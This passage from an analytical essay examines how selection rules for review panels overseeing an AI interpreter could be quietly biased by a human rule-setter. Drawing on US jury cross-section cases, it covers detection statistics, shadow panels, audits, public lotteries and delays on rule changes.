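*Berghuis* was a much harder case. An all-white jury in Kent County, Michigan, convicted Diapolis Smith of murder in 1993, some years before the county's software error. The county assigned jurors to its local courts first and sent the rest to the court that tried felonies. Grand Rapids had 85 percent of the county's Black residents, so Smith argued that its local court was taking Black jurors away from the felony court. County officials had come to believe this too, and they reversed the order a month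 after his jury was chosen. The comparative disparity then fell only from 18 to 15.1 percent.

Smith lost unanimously. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who had argued for Duren as a lawyer, wrote that Smith had not shown that the order of assignment caused the shortfall. He had not compared the felony court's pools with those in Grand Rapids or those of the federal court for the same area. Because this was a federal review of a state ruling, he could also win only if the state court had been unreasonable.

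Better statistics from the before-and-after comparison probably could not have changed the outcome for him. A change from 18 to 15.1 percent means the Black share of the pool rose by about 0.2 percentage points. To detect such a small change reliably, an expert would need about 200,000 jurors from before the reversal and as many from after it.

Smith also blamed other practices, including the use of old addresses, the acceptance of unverified hardship excuses and the failure to follow up on unanswered letters. The Court replied that it had never clearly established that a defendant could win by pointing to several factors that might have contributed. Slow steering would look much like the practices Smith listed, so a panel's designer should let challengers rely on the combined effect of small filters. An auditor can calculate that effect by multiplying the filters' measured pass rates.

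In a more recent case in Manhattan federal court, Ellva Slaughter, charged with illegally possessing a gun, showed that Black and Hispanic people were underrepresented among the court's qualified jurors. His expert blamed the court's reliance on voter lists, its four-year gap between updates and its failure to send a second questionnaire, but offered little data. The Second Circuit rejected the challenge in August 2024 because Slaughter had not proved systematic exclusion. According to Law360, the court left room for a later case with better evidence.

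The court then hired its own experts. One estimated people's race from their surnames and addresses, because the voter lists did not record it. The Southern District of New York's March 2025 *Report on the Jury System* reports that the source list closely matched the adult citizen population and that undelivered letters added no imbalance. But Black and Hispanic people returned the questionnaire less often than white people. That points to the lack of follow-up, the third practice on Slaughter's list. The court had begun sending a second questionnaire in early 2024, too late for the study to measure the effect.

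The court's experts could locate the problem because they had its records. A designer who wants challenges to work should give the same records to challengers, or to an expert acting for them.

### Why slow steering is hard to see

Imagine that loose readers make up half of a community, and that selection rules have reduced their share of the panel seats to 45 percent. The number of seats an auditor must examine to detect the change is

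[(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.45 × 0.55)) ÷ 0.05]² ≈ 780

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the auditor an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall. She would need about 31 panels of 25 members.

With 30 hearings a year and a new panel for each, that would take about a year. But if 200 people serve two-year terms and supply every panel, she gains only 100 new people a year, because counting the same member again adds no new information. The table shows how long she would wait under that design. One, two and five of the small filters described earlier would produce the shares of 48.7, 47.4 and 43.6 percent, respectively.

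| Loose readers' share of seats | Seats needed | Panels of 25 | Years with 100 new members a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48.7% | 11,900 | 480 | 119 |
| 47.4% | 3,000 | 120 | 30 |
| 45% | 780 | 31 | 8 |
| 43.6% | 480 | 19 | 5 |

A rule-setter could also avoid detection by changing the rules gradually. If he adds one filter every four years and the auditor compares each group of members with the previous one, she will see only drops of about 1.3 points, well within the range of chance. She needs a fixed baseline from before the first change, and a new survey of the population from time to time in case public opinion has changed.

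If the auditor tests every year with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in twenty years is 64 percent. A single bad result should therefore lead to a closer look at the filters before anyone makes an accusation. The auditor can also get a larger sample by testing earlier stages, where thousands of people receive letters.

### Anonymous surveys and shadow panels

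These figures assume that somebody has recorded which members read the text loosely. Ordinary records would show members' age, sex and address but not their opinions. An auditor could try to predict opinions from those traits, but she would be building the same tool that a rule-setter needs to steer the panel.

A safer method is an anonymous survey in which an independent auditor asks the pool and a random sample of the community the same questions about disputed clauses, recording only which group each answer came from. Detecting a five-percentage-point difference takes about 1,560 answers from each group, so the auditor would probably have to combine pools from several years. Asking the questions before and after a competence test would show whether the test favours one reading of the clauses.

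Nobody can win a seat by lying in such a survey, but people might still hide an unpopular view if they doubt that the survey is anonymous. Many of those who ignored the summons will ignore the survey too. They will be missing from both sides of the comparison, which hides the effect of non-response.

A **shadow panel** would test decisions directly. An independent body would draw 25 people from the whole community without the optional filters and give them the same case and evidence as the real panel. Their decision would not count. Members of both panels would vote privately before discussion, since 25 separate votes provide more information than one joint decision. If the real panels leaned five points away from the community, detecting it would take just over 60 pairs of panels with different members.

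*Duren* contains a rough precedent. The federal court serving Jackson County drew jurors from the same population under different rules, and nearly 40 percent of them were women. That made it hard to argue that women in the area were unavailable.

Shadow panels are expensive, and their members know that their votes have no effect. Members also have to agree to take part, so a shadow panel may share some of the real panel's bias. High pay and repeated invitations would reduce that bias, and the body running the exercise should publish how many people refused.

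### Keeping the interpreter away from the rules

Giving control of the selection rules to a body that the operator neither appoints nor pays would remove the most obvious motive for steering. Its members could still favour their own reading of the text, and whoever appoints them would gain influence over the panels. Approval by a second body helps only if the two are separate, which is not the case for federal jury plans, because judges both write and approve them.

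The AI interpreter should have no authority over disputes about selection. Its rulings on other matters could still change the pool if the selection rules used a phrase from the founding text, such as "members in good standing". The rules therefore need their own definitions, which the interpreter cannot alter. The drawback is that the same words may mean one thing for panel service and another elsewhere in the community's law.

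### Letting outsiders check the process

A **verifiable public lottery** like the Michigan assembly's would stop an organiser from picking favourites at the draw. Baharav and Flanigan found that converting their algorithm's results into such a lottery had little or no effect on the highest and lowest chances of selection. De Azevedo and Gölz show that their maximum-entropy method can also use a physical draw. But a public lottery would not affect any of the five small filters, because they act before the draw.

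**Published counts at each filter** would reveal any filter that affected a recorded trait. Counts by area, for example, would have revealed the Hartford error. But the counts would not reveal a filter that changed the balance of opinion without changing the mix of ages, sexes and addresses. A rule-setter could also use them to learn which filters remove which people.

Privacy limits what an organiser can publish. In a small community, a table showing that two members of a religious minority failed a test may identify them. The organiser could merge small groups in the public figures and give the full records to an auditor bound by confidentiality. Nobody should compile a list linking names to opinions about the text, because someone could use it to harm the people named.

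An **outside audit** can find faults that the organiser missed or preferred not to look for. It is weaker when the organiser chooses the auditor, sets the questions and decides what happens next. The Manhattan court did all three, though it published its main findings. A review panel's auditor should have a fixed term, access to every stage and the right to publish without permission. Even with these powers, she cannot repeal a rule, and she may miss a tilt of one or two points for decades.

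A **right to challenge the pool** would give the people affected a way to force a change. In American law, a constitutional equal protection claim requires proof of deliberate discrimination, as does *Batson*'s test for strikes. A fair cross-section claim does not, but Chernoff (2014) found that at least ten federal circuits and nineteen states had wrongly rejected such claims for lack of that proof. A rule-setter who leaves no record of his motives would be safe under that approach. For a review panel, a measured gap and a filter that explains it should be enough to make the rule-setter justify the filter.

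Losing parties might use this right to delay every ruling they dislike. A deadline before each hearing would limit that, with an exception for faults nobody could have known of at the time. The remedy should include both correcting the rule and drawing a new panel.

### Slowing changes without freezing bad rules

A delay before new rules take effect would stop a rule-setter from changing the pool for a case already on its way. It would also give opponents time to repeal the rules. If two evenly matched camps compete for control in a vote every four years, and one camp's change takes effect only after two more votes, the other camp has a 75 percent chance of winning at least one and repealing the change in time. A delay would do little against a rule-setter who controls the process for decades. It would also hold up corrections, so fixing an error in how officials apply an existing rule should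 not count as a change.

Expiry dates work against old exclusions that nobody would adopt today. If every exclusion lapsed after eight years, its supporters would have to defend it again with current figures on whom it removed. But a determined rule-setter could keep renewing it. A camp could also let the selection rules lapse on purpose, so that no panel could be validly chosen and the interpreter's rulings would stand unreviewed. The founding rules should therefore provide a default selection method, such as a random draw from all adult members of the community.

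Protecting selection rules from tampering may also make bad rules last longer. Alabama kept its character test for at least 35 years after the Supreme Court overturned Clarence Norris's conviction, and requiring two bodies to approve every change would have made the test harder to remove. A designer could instead require both bodies to approve any new exclusion but let either repeal one alone. A rule-setter could still abuse this by repealing only the exclusions that keep his own supporters out, so the auditor should compare the pool before and after each repeal, as she would for a new restriction.
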